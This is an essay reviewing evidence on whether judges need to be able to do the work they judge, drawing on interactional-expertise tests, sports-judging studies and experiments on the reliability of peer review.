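In one of their experiments, blind people pretended to be sighted while answering questions from sighted people. In another, sighted people pretended to be blind. The blind people were much more convincing. Collins and Evans's explanation is that blind people spend their lives listening to sighted people talk, while few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people.

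Before the experiments with blind people, Collins took a test of this kind himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

Collins and Evans argue that some people can judge a craft they have never practised, an ability they call *technical connoisseurship*. A published summary of their scheme, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, gives the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without ever having laid any. The architect has experience of how people in the trade judge tiling.

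### Collins as a marker

The first test showed only that Collins could talk like a physicist. A second test, in 2015, came closer to testing whether he could judge one. A physicist at Cardiff wrote eight new questions, one of which asked whether ten times more laser power would make a detector more sensitive, and at which frequencies. Collins answered them, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Several groups of markers then scored the 72 answers in random order, from 1 for "does not know GW physics" to 4 for "knows GW physics". A perfect total was 32.

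| Markers | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Other physicists' answers | Social scientists' answers | Collins's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his research | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 physicists from unrelated fields | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

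When gravitational-wave physicists were the judges, the scores they gave their colleagues and the other physicists differed by 8 points. When Collins judged, the difference was 10 points, so he could tell specialists from non-specialists at least as well as the specialists could. The two social scientists who did not know the research could hardly tell the groups apart.

But Collins could answer the questions himself, nearly as well as the physicists, so he was not judging work above his own level. The markers who told the groups apart best were the ones who could answer well, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. The test supports Collins and Evans on a different point, that someone can gain this knowledge without doing any physics, as Collins had.

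It also shows how fluency goes out of date. One question was why a future detector would be built underground. Collins was sure that the physicists had got it wrong and marked them down, but after many inquiries he found that the mistake was his. He had believed that the main problem was wind changing the density of the air, and thus its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. Physicists had thought so too when he was closer to the field, but had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A referee in his position could have confidently rejected correct work.

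Collins designed this test, took it and marked it, and only a handful of other people took part. The gravitational-wave physicists' marks served as the standard, so the results measure agreement with specialists, not accuracy.

### The missing mathematics

*Spot the physicist*, a sceptical 2008 review in Physics World of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, pointed out that an obvious way to tell a sociologist from a physicist is to set a mathematical problem. Collins and Evans had banned mathematical questions from their test. According to the review, they argued that physicists don't use mathematics when they talk in meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals, and that many physicists don't need it at all. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

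The critic seems to be right about refereeing. Friedlander and Iwaniec could not have gone through Zhang's proof line by line without using mathematics. A fluent outsider refereeing a less mathematical paper might see that a method is out of date or that the authors have ignored a known source of noise, but would probably miss an error in a calculation.

The reviewer also argued that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. Collins's last two markers were physicists from other fields, one from optics and the other from particle physics. On average, their marks for the specialists and the other physicists differed by only 4 points, and one of them marked almost at random. This is weak evidence against the reviewer, because there were only two markers and they were marking short answers in words. Given a full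 paper and several days, they could have checked its calculations, which Collins couldn't do.

By 2015 Collins and Evans were making fairly modest claims for interactional expertise in core science. They acknowledged the ban on mathematics, and described an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Barish said that a small prototype had already shown low enough noise, so the full-size detector only needed to be longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration planned for the full-size detector. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, but he called this technical noise, which takes hard work to deal with, rather than fundamental noise. Collins had found a gap in the argument without being able to do the physics. He still thought the decision should stay with Barish,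 because scientists have to take responsibility for such judgements.

Other critics think that contact with the practical work matters more than Collins and Evans allow. Collins and Evans reply that people who spend more time around the work also hear more of the talk, so if they understand the work better, either could be the reason. The same problem makes Collins and Evans's theory hard to test. Its supporters can say that an outsider who fails a test hadn't talked to specialists for long enough, and critics can say that one who passes must have picked up some practical experience.

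### Judging downwards

Another part of the scheme seems to conflict with the example of the architect and the tiles. Collins and Evans hold that insiders, who judge from a real understanding of the subject, can reliably judge only people whose expertise is no greater than their own. They call this *downward discrimination*, and the published summary gives peer review as its example. If referees could judge only in this way, it would be hard to see how a journal could reliably recognise a paper better than anything its referees could write.

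Part of the answer is that the rule compares people, while referees judge individual pieces of work. Friedlander and Iwaniec knew at least as much about prime numbers as Zhang did, so refereeing his paper counted as downward discrimination, even though they could not have produced the proof themselves.

This doesn't help the architect, who is worse at tiling than the tiler. The rule could still hold if "expertise" means understanding rather than skill. Collins and Evans believe that a fluent outsider can understand a practice as well as the people who do it, so the outsider would be judging equals. They also say that peer review would be impossible without interactional expertise, which fits this reading. But this reading brings them close to Kruger and Dunning, since on both views judges need to understand roughly as much as the people they judge.

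Insiders also know things about each other. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused a long controversy, published a paper linking those detections to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like a discovery that might win a Nobel Prize. Collins asked physicists in the field and found that nobody else had read it, because they no longer trusted Weber. This kind of knowledge saves specialists a lot of time, and Collins says it takes years to acquire. It is useless for judging an unknown author, and mathematicians who relied on it alone would have ignored Zhang.

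### Where the two views predict different results

On both views, people who know nothing about a field will judge its work badly, so comparing experts with laypeople can't show which view is right. A better test would compare judges who are equally familiar with a field but differ in whether they can do the work. Those who can should judge more accurately if judging needs the maker's skill, but should have little advantage if fluency in the field is enough. Gymnastics judges, some of whom once competed, and novice referees offer roughly this comparison.

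The type of mistake should matter too. On the first view, people who can't do a calculation will miss errors in it, however long they have spent around people who can. Collins and Evans can accept that and still expect fluent outsiders to be good at spotting outdated assumptions, weak choices of method and questions that nobody in the field cares about. Practitioners from a neighbouring field should be good at finding errors in calculations but worse at spotting these other problems.

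Training experiments could also test whether judging is a separate skill. Researchers could teach one group to do a task and have another group spend the same number of hours judging examples and discussing them with experts. If the second group judged just as well as the first but still couldn't do the task, that would be strong evidence for a separate skill of judging. Kruger and Dunning's fourth study only tried teaching people to do the task.

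The views also differ about what happens as the work gets better. If judges mark against what they would have done, their marks should stop rising once the work passes their own level, as happened with Dunning's perfect scorers. Collins and Evans would expect a fluent judge's marks to keep rising as long as specialists in the field could explain to each other why the work is good. If the work is beyond everyone in the field, there may be no such specialists, and judges would have to rely on whatever reasons come with the work, as far as they can follow them.

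## Whether people who can do the work judge it better

Gymnastics allows a fairly clean comparison between judges who can do the work and judges who can't, because they all learn the same rules but only some have ever been able to do the exercises they score. In 2012 Alexandra Pizzera of the German Sport University Cologne showed 58 judges videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. She set a reference score for each video, using detailed video analysis and the ratings of expert judges who could replay it in slow motion. She then measured the judges' accuracy by how close their scores were to the reference scores.

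Pizzera (2015) reports in *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* that judges who could do the skill themselves were more accurate, and that this ability explained 26% of the variance in judges' results. If about half of the judges had it, the two groups differed by roughly 1.2 standard deviations. A randomly chosen judge who could do the skill would then be more accurate than a randomly chosen judge who couldn't about four times in five.

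The effect was also very specific. Once Pizzera accounted for whether a judge could do this skill, general experience as a gymnast didn't improve the prediction, and neither did experience of judging or watching. This is what Kruger and Dunning's argument predicts, but it is a problem for Collins and Evans's, since all 58 judges were qualified to talk about gymnastics and score it.

But the result did not hold for the vault. Pizzera, Möller and Plessner (2018), in *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, asked 35 judges to score 21 gymnasts and tracked where the judges looked. Judges with a higher licence were more accurate, but judges who could do the vault were no more accurate than those who couldn't. Being able to do the vault did affect where judges looked. Those who could do it had gaze patterns similar to those of the highly licensed judges, except that they paid more attention to the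 gymnasts' feet.

With 35 judges, a study would usually detect an advantage as large as the one on the beam, but it could easily miss an advantage half as large. So the advantage on the vault was probably smaller than on the beam, and may have been zero. It isn't clear why the two exercises should differ.

### Licensed judges and students who could vault

Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas (2012), in *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, compared 23 licensed judges with 23 sports students. The judges had about eight years' experience, but none had ever been able to do a handspring on the vault. The students could do one but had never judged gymnastics and did not know the judging guidelines. Both groups scored the same 20 handsprings from 0 to 8, after seeing three examples with their typical scores.

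The two groups ranked the handsprings in nearly the same order (correlation 0.87). The students' scores were about one point lower on average, perhaps because the three examples had more influence on the students, who had no scoring habits of their own.

The judges and students seem to have reached similar rankings in different ways. The judges' scores followed nine measurements that correspond to criteria in the guidelines, such as the speed at take-off and the angle at which the gymnast's body meets the vault. The students' scores were more closely related to how much the whole movement resembled a model handspring. These details could be partly due to chance, because 20 handsprings are few for fitting nine measurements.

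Heinen and his colleagues had no reference scores, so the 0.87 measures how closely the groups agreed, not how accurate either was. It also compares group averages, which hide a lot of individual error when taken over 23 people. They didn't test anyone who could neither vault nor judge, and such people might have ranked the handsprings nearly as well if the differences were obvious.

### Doing and watching

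People who can do a gymnastics skill have usually spent years in gyms watching others do it and hearing coaches correct them. To separate the effects of doing and watching, researchers need people who have watched a sport for years without playing it.

*Foul or dive?* (Renden, Kerstens and colleagues, 2012) compared 12 football fans who use wheelchairs with 31 referees, 17 skilled players and a group of novices. Participants watched clips of tackles and judged whether each fall was a foul or a dive. A panel of experts had already classified the falls after watching replays from several angles.

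| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Referees | 72.2% |
| Skilled players | 72.0% |
| Fans who use wheelchairs | 61.1% |
| Novices | 57.4% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The players, who had no referee training, did as well as the referees. The fans did little better than the novices, so watching football evidently doesn't teach people much about spotting dives.

This is weak evidence against Collins and Evans, who think outsiders learn a field by talking to its practitioners for years, because referees don't correct fans who watch on television. The study also doesn't show how good a referee who had never played would be, since most sports officials start out as athletes. Pizzera describes a similar study of pole vaulting with the same problem. Judges and athletes were about equally good at spotting illegal contact with the bar, and spectators were worse, but some of the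 judges had been pole vaulters.

There is some evidence that physical practice helps even without watching. In an experiment that both Pizzera and Heinen's team cite, people learned unfamiliar arm movements while blindfolded, and afterwards they were better at recognising those movements by sight. Pizzera suggests this is because the brain uses some of the same mechanisms to make a movement and to perceive it. However, the experiment tested recognition, which is very different from scoring.

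Pizzera and Markus Raab tested whether practising an action makes people better at judging it. For six weeks, one group of expert footballers practised faking fouls, a second group watched them, and a third did neither. All three groups then judged clips of doubtful tackles. The players who had practised were no better at first, but did better on a later test. In her review, Pizzera describes this result as a benefit in one place and, in the conclusion, as a case where physical practice did not help. I would not put much weight on a delayed effect in one experiment either way.

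The value of having played also seems to vary by sport. Pizzera and Raab surveyed 370 German officials and compared each official's performance with their years of officiating, playing and watching. Years of officiating best predicted performance in handball, ice hockey and trampoline, and years of playing also predicted it in ice hockey and trampoline. In football, years of watching was the best predictor. The study measured performance by written exams and by reports from observers and coaches, and an observer may well give a better report to someone with a long career.

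Some sporting bodies already assume that people who can do the work judge it better. In Germany, people must have won medals in dressage before they can judge it. This rule may be sensible, but if dressage is more like the vault than the beam, it excludes good judges without improving the judging.

### Newcomers as conference reviewers

In research, the closest equivalent to these comparisons comes from the 2020 meeting of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether people with little or no publishing record could review for the conference. They invited master's students and junior PhD students, mostly at five leading American universities, to try out by each reviewing one of 19 unpublished papers.

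Of the 187 people who received a paper, 134 sent in a review. The papers' authors, the research team and an outside expert read the reviews, and the team picked the 52 people whose reviews impressed everyone who read them. All 52 became reviewers for the conference. Each got three papers, a senior researcher they could ask questions, and extra reminders.

The conference's meta-reviewers, senior researchers who each oversee about 20 submissions, then rated reviews as below (1), meeting (2) or exceeding (3) expectations. They did not know which reviewers were the newcomers.

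| | Newcomers | Reviewers the organisers invited | Reviewers who put themselves forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of reviews (1–3) | 2.26 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| Mean length in characters | 4,759 | 2,953 | 2,647 |
| Expertise, by their own account (1–4) | 2.83 | 3.01 | 2.92 |
| Confidence, by their own account (1–4) | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.02 |

The ordinary reviewers averaged 2.08 overall, 0.18 below the newcomers. Raising 18 in every 100 ordinary reviews by one grade would close that gap.

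The ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. The conference did not define quality, and meta-reviewers may have been impressed by long reviews, though even a long, careful review can miss a fatal mistake. Nobody checked whether the newcomers' criticisms were right or whether the newcomers had missed anything serious.

The newcomers also had an easier job, with fewer papers to review (ordinary reviewers averaged 5.4 each) and papers closer to their interests. Many first submitted reviews that discussed the authors instead of the paper, and the organisers asked them to fix this. They may also have tried harder because it was their first time. At NeurIPS the same year, first-time reviewers also got better ratings than experienced ones, though by a smaller margin. Volunteering alone doesn't explain the result, since the reviewers who had put themselves forward got the lowest ratings.

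The team chose the newcomers because they had just written a good review. So the experiment shows that a conference can find good reviewers among people with little research experience, but not that such people generally review as well as experienced researchers. Most of the newcomers could also do some research, since 77% had published something.

The tryout allows a fairer comparison, because the people choosing did not know the candidates' publication records. From the percentages that Stelmakh and his colleagues report, about 32 of the 134 candidates had met the conference's usual requirement of two papers at leading venues, and about 12 of those were chosen. That is 38%, compared with 39% of the other candidates. Among these students, those who had published more did not tend to write better reviews.

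### Senior researchers and prolific authors

*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) examined the same question among established researchers. It surveyed 306 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their careers and training, and compared their answers with the 1-to-5 ratings the journal's editors had given 2,856 of their reviews. Professors did not write better reviews than junior colleagues, and people who had led a funded research project did not write better ones than people who hadn't.

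A few reviewer characteristics, such as working in a university hospital or sitting on a journal's editorial board, were associated with better reviews. But even a prediction based on all the information together was barely better than chance. Given one superior review and one that was only satisfactory, it would pick the superior one about 53% of the time.

Earlier studies found much the same. Evans, McNutt and Fletcher (1993), in *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews*, studied 201 reviewers at a journal of internal medicine. Good reviews came from 37% of full professors, 39% of associate professors, and 51% of assistant professors and fellows, a difference that could be due to chance. Callaham and Tercier add that prolific authors in that study did no better than others. They also describe a study at the *BMJ* in which only being under 40 and having training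 in statistics or epidemiology were associated with better reviews, and these explained 2% of the variance.

These studies don't show that knowing how to do research is irrelevant to judging it, because nearly everyone in them was a doctor working in the field. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* also stopped using reviewers who regularly wrote poor reviews, so those who remained were bound to be more alike. Rank is a weak sign of whether someone could have written the paper they reviewed, and a busy professor may know more than a junior colleague but put less effort into the review. As at ICML, the ratings reflect what editors thought of the reviews.

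Forecasting offers a firmer standard because predictions can be checked against the actual result. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) describes a study in which academics predicted the results of an experiment on the border between economics and psychology. Full professors did no better than PhD students, and people with many publications and citations did no better than people with few. So the medical results probably don't just reflect editors' tastes.

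Journals have had little success in training people to review better. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* lists several attempts. Neither written feedback from editors nor workshops improved later reviews, although people liked the workshops. One teaching package helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit was gone within six months. This makes selection a likelier explanation than mentoring for why the ICML newcomers did well, though nobody tested the two separately.

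### Circus performers and their managers

People who make creative work often complain that those who select it have no feel for it. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (2016), Justin Berg of Stanford studied circus performers and the managers who decide which acts go into a show.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes a study in which Berg recruited 177 performers, 120 managers, 42 people who did both jobs, and 150 members of the public. Each watched ten videos of new acts and predicted how audiences would respond. Berg compared the predictions with the reactions of 13,248 other people, who each rated one video and could share it or give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

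Performers predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, and managers were no better than the public. People who did both jobs came in between. In *Run It By Your Peers*, the psychologist Adam Grant says performers were about twice as accurate as managers at predicting how often people would share a video. Managers were also 56% more likely to rank a strong, unusual act at least five places too low in a list of ten.

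Performers lost this advantage when judging their own acts, which they overrated. According to Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*, they also lost some of it if they had previously succeeded with poor ideas.

This is weaker support for letting makers judge than it seems, because most of the managers used to be performers, according to Lee (2016) in an article for Stanford's business school. They had done the work and presumably still understood it, but unlike the makers, they now spent their time evaluating acts instead of inventing them.

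Berg tested this explanation in a laboratory. He randomly assigned some people to come up with ideas for new products and others to list criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already rated. Those who had come up with ideas were more likely to rank first the idea consumers had rated highest. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been about equally creative. Berg thinks that looking for new ideas keeps people open to unusual ones, while listing criteria focuses them on what has worked before.

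If he's right, judges could get some of the benefit without being able to make anything good. A manager could spend an hour inventing bad circus acts before judging other people's. But the best product idea in the experiment was also very novel, so inventing may just have made people favour novelty. That would be less useful for sorting novel ideas that are mostly bad. The circus study also measured what audiences liked, which is a reasonable goal for a circus but not a way for a journal to check whether a theorem is true.

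### How much the ability is worth

Only the two gymnastics studies with reference scores directly compare qualified judges who can do what they are judging with those who cannot. Judges who could do it had a large advantage in one study and none in the other. For trained judges, the advantage could therefore be anywhere from nothing to about a standard deviation, depending on the task. The footballers' 11-point lead over the fans suggests that the advantage may be more reliable among people with no training as judges.

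Judges who can't do the work can still judge it well. The licensed judges who had never managed a handspring ranked handsprings almost exactly as the students did, and on the vault a better licence mattered more than being able to do the exercise. Training and practice at judging can apparently make up for a lack of ability, at least in sports with written rules on what judges should look for. Journals give referees much vaguer instructions, which may be one reason training referees has achieved so little.

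Ability is also a matter of degree. The students in Heinen's study had learned the handspring on a university course, while the gymnasts they scored had trained for at least seven years. The students could do a handspring, but probably not one as good as the best they saw, so even the judges who could do the work were often judging work above their own level.

It's hard to say how far this applies to mathematics or other research. If gymnasts judge better because they know how a movement feels, there may be nothing similar for someone reading a proof. A mathematician who has used a technique may know where it tends to go wrong, which would help in much the same way. But the reviewing studies compared reviewers by rank and publications, and did not check whether they had used the methods in the papers they were reviewing.

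## How reliably journal referees find errors and rank papers

Editors' ratings show whether a review impressed the editor, not whether the referee caught the paper's mistakes. To measure that, researchers need papers whose mistakes they already know, so several teams have deliberately put mistakes into papers.

### Errors that researchers planted

In the 1990s Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, added eight errors to a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 possible reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

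For a study published in 1998, William Baxt and his colleagues wrote a fake paper about a trial of a migraine drug and put ten major errors in it. Reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* who recommended rejecting the paper found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who recommended accepting it found 17%. About two-thirds of the reviewers missed the fact that the results did not support the conclusions.

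Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger experiment with about 600 *BMJ* reviewers, who each received up to three papers. The papers were real reports of trials comparing ways to organise medical care, and Schroter's team had added nine major and five minor errors to each. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day training workshop, another got a self-teaching package in the post, and a third got no training.

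On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The training helped a little:

| Training | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

By the third paper, about six months later, the differences in the number of errors found could have been due to chance. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten trials of reviewer training, but only one counted errors, and that trial's figures closely match the *BMJ*'s for the third paper. The evidence on training referees to find errors therefore seems to come from a single experiment.

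Counting the errors reviewers report may understate how many they can find. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed the *BMJ* paper with eight errors without knowing it was a test. She told the editors that it had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted more, but they never asked. She suspects that many other reviewers also wrote just enough to get the paper rejected and went back to their own work.

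*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't. For example, each paper described a trial that had not assigned people to groups in a properly random way. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed this, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter's team accepted that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection. But if that were the main reason for the low counts, the reviewers who recommended rejection should have found fewer errors than the others.

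For each of the second and third papers, about a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejection. Some of them may have asked for major revisions, a milder mistake than accepting a bad paper as it stands.

Every paper in these experiments had errors added to it, so none of the experiments shows how often referees reject sound work. The self-teaching package raised the share of reviewers recommending rejection from 76% to 92%, which was an improvement for these papers. But if the package made reviewers harsher in general, they would also have rejected more sound papers.

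Journals usually ask more than one referee. If each finds 29% of the major errors, and their misses are independent, three referees will find 64% between them. In practice, some errors are much easier to see than others. In all three papers, the *BMJ*'s reviewers found the faulty random assignment more often than any other error, and they were particularly bad at noticing errors about the context of the study. If each referee has a 60% chance of finding each error in the easiest third and a 13% chance of finding each of the others, the average is still about 29%, but three referees will find only 54% between them.

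### Mistakes in published AI papers

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for accidental errors in 2,500 AI papers that had passed review at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, or at the journal TMLR.

They used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to search each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid steps in proofs and text that contradicts a table. A second run of the model then checked each supposed mistake and discarded those it classified as false alarms. The system reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers. Most were minor. But 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers had at least one reported mistake that could change a result or mislead a reader.

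One paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Another claimed to prove that its method never gives two different graphs the same representation, but a step in the proof did not follow.

Bianchi and his colleagues checked all 316 mistakes that the AI system had reported in 60 papers, each of which had at least one reported mistake that was potentially serious. They confirmed 263, or 83%. If the same share of its other reports is correct, the average number of mistakes per paper is about 3.9 rather than 4.66. The checkers knew what the AI had reported, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

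They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of the team's own papers, and the system found 60% of the errors. It probably missed many accidental mistakes too, so the true number of mistakes per paper could easily be higher than 3.9.

These results show that mistakes often get past review, but not what share of mistakes referees catch. Nobody recorded how many mistakes the papers had at submission, and authors may have added new ones while revising. Conferences also don't expect every reviewer to check everything. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, reviewers who chose the "fairly confident" option were also stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics.

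Serious accidental errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 papers, some of them withdrawn preprints. The papers' authors had admitted all the errors, and 32 had led to retractions. The best AI model tested found only 21% of the 91. That model was older than GPT-5, so the gap between 21% and 60% doesn't measure how much harder these errors were to find. Stronger models have since replaced both.

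### How often judges agree

The two NeurIPS committees of 2014 agreed on 123 of 166 papers, though much of that agreement could be due to chance. Researchers correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that compares the actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

| Decision | Papers | Papers expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 22 | 11.4 |
| Only the first accepts | 21 | 31.6 |
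| Only the second accepts | 22 | 32.6 |
| Both committees reject | 101 | 90.4 |

The last column shows the agreement expected if each committee had accepted the same number of papers but picked them at random. They would have agreed on about 102 of the 166 papers. The committees actually agreed on 21 more than that, out of a possible 64 more, so kappa is 21 divided by 64, or 0.33. A kappa of 0 means that judges agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

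*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference, which received more than five times as many submissions as the 2014 conference. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, which gives a kappa of 0.34. They were about as consistent as the committees in 2014, although many researchers had complained that growth was making reviewing more random.

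Individual referees agree less than committees do. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. This may be too high, because small studies tended to report more agreement than large ones, and the researchers think this is because small studies that find little agreement often go unpublished. They found no clear difference in agreement between the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences.

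Many of these studies used numerical ratings, for which Bornmann and his colleagues report an average *intraclass correlation* of 0.34. This means about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between manuscripts, and the rest came from differences between referees.

Averaging several referees' ratings gives a more reliable score, because some of their differences cancel out. If one referee's ratings have an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k referees' ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.34, the reliability is 0.61 with three referees and 0.76 with six. A journal would therefore need about six referees per paper to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly treat as good. The formula measures how well referees agree, so a high value doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

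In 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tested whether journals would accept articles they had already published. They took 12 articles that leading psychology journals had published 18 to 32 months earlier, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each one to the same journal. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, which left nine articles to go through review. The journals rejected eight of the nine, in many cases for what the referees called serious flaws in the methods.

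These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had rejected articles at random at that rate, they would have rejected at least eight of the nine about 44% of the time. If each article had had a 50% chance of acceptance, as papers accepted by one NeurIPS committee had with another, the journals would have rejected at least eight only about 2% of the time.

So the journals may have been close to choosing at random, but there are other explanations. Reviewers could see the authors' affiliations, which Peters and Ceci had changed from prestigious universities to invented institutions with names like the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. The findings may also have seemed less new two years later. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so their experiment can't separate these effects.

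### Telling good papers from the best

Referees seem to be better at telling bad papers from acceptable ones than at telling good papers from the best. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the papers NeurIPS picks for talks or other special attention. In 2021, two committees reviewing the same papers made 54 such picks between them and agreed on only three papers.

Beygelzimer and colleagues' figures also show that one committee's favourites fared little better with the other committee than its ordinary acceptances did. The other committee rejected 26 of the 54 favourites (48%) and 177 of the 347 ordinary acceptances (51%). Senior organisers also considered how widely a paper would appeal when they chose the favourites, so the result does not only reflect reviewers' ability to recognise quality.

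Cortes and Lawrence found a difference between accepted and rejected papers that seems to support the same conclusion. The correlation between scores and citations was only 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, but 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace.

Some of this difference would appear even if reviewers were equally good at judging all papers. Accepted papers are the top quarter, so their scores are closer together, which lowers the correlation. If scores and citations both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.3 across all papers, the correlation would be about 0.22 in the bottom three-quarters and 0.15 in the top quarter. The actual correlation in the top quarter was only 0.05, so reviewers probably were worse at judging the better papers, but by less than the two correlations suggest.

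The study by Siler and his colleagues, in which three medical journals rejected the 14 most cited articles, is also weaker evidence than it appears. The journals accepted only 62 of the 819 articles whose citations the study compared. If they had picked 62 at random, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. The result makes it unlikely that the journals were very good at recognising the best articles, but it doesn't show that they were worse than chance.

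The economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found a stronger relationship in submissions to four leading economics journals, where referees' recommendations strongly predicted later citations and editors followed the recommendations closely. This is consistent with the NeurIPS results because Card and DellaVigna looked at papers of all qualities, and referees could produce such a relationship just by separating weak papers from decent ones.

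Card and DellaVigna also found that when referees gave similar recommendations, papers by authors who had published a lot went on to get more citations. Referees may have held these authors to a higher standard, or other researchers may cite well-known people more than their work deserves. Card and DellaVigna surveyed specialists and found no sign of such excess citation, but it could still affect other studies that use citations to judge referees.

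Citations are a weak standard for other reasons too. A paper can get many citations because it describes a widely used dataset, or because it is wrong and many people correct it. Acceptance by a famous journal also brings a paper more readers, so the referees' decision partly causes the citations used to test it. This makes referees look more accurate than they are.

Clear writing probably helps too. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted the citations of accepted papers better than the scores they gave, with a correlation of 0.25 between confidence and citations. Cortes and Lawrence think this is because reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also cite more.

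### Taste, time and ability

Referees may fail because they have too little time, have different tastes from other referees, or lack the ability to judge the work. Only a lack of ability bears on whether people can judge work they couldn't have produced, and most of these studies can't separate it from the other two causes.

Differences in taste probably explain much of the disagreement about which papers to accept. Beygelzimer and her colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers on which the 2021 committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the reviewers said the paper was borderline. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision even after reading the other committee's reviews, and in only 7% did they change their minds.

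Missed errors explain few of these disagreements. The conference planned to accept any paper that at least one committee had accepted, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected only four of the 203 disputed papers for such a flaw, and in two more, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Both committees may have missed other fatal flaws.

The same organisers surveyed authors and found that co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. The co-authors had written the papers, so they can't have lacked the time or ability to understand them. If even they disagree this often, reviewers will disagree a lot however good they are.

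Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure the role of opinion directly. After adjusting for some reviewers being more generous than others, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from views that a paper's other reviewers did not share. If that were right, the average scores from two committees of three reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. We would expect that figure if reviewers shared only about 30% of the variation, which is close to what Bornmann and his colleagues found at journals. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, which would make them seem to share more than they did. The unshared views include misunderstandings and missed errors as well as taste, and we can't separate these using the scores alone.

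*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on reviewers' knowledge and effort from about 89,000 reviews of grant applications for four Norwegian funders. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less.

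Ignorance of the subject doesn't seem to be the main reason grant reviewers disagree, and closer study makes only a small difference. But the funders didn't assign reviewers at random, so the experts may have received the harder applications. Grant reviewers are also predicting how well a project will go, which leaves more room for opinion than checking a finished paper.

Time may matter more for finding errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers spent about two hours on each paper, while the referees of Zhang's proof spent days. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers who missed the deadline wrote shorter reviews and gave higher scores, though they were less confident in their reviews. They may have missed problems because they were short of time, but they may also differ from other reviewers in other ways.

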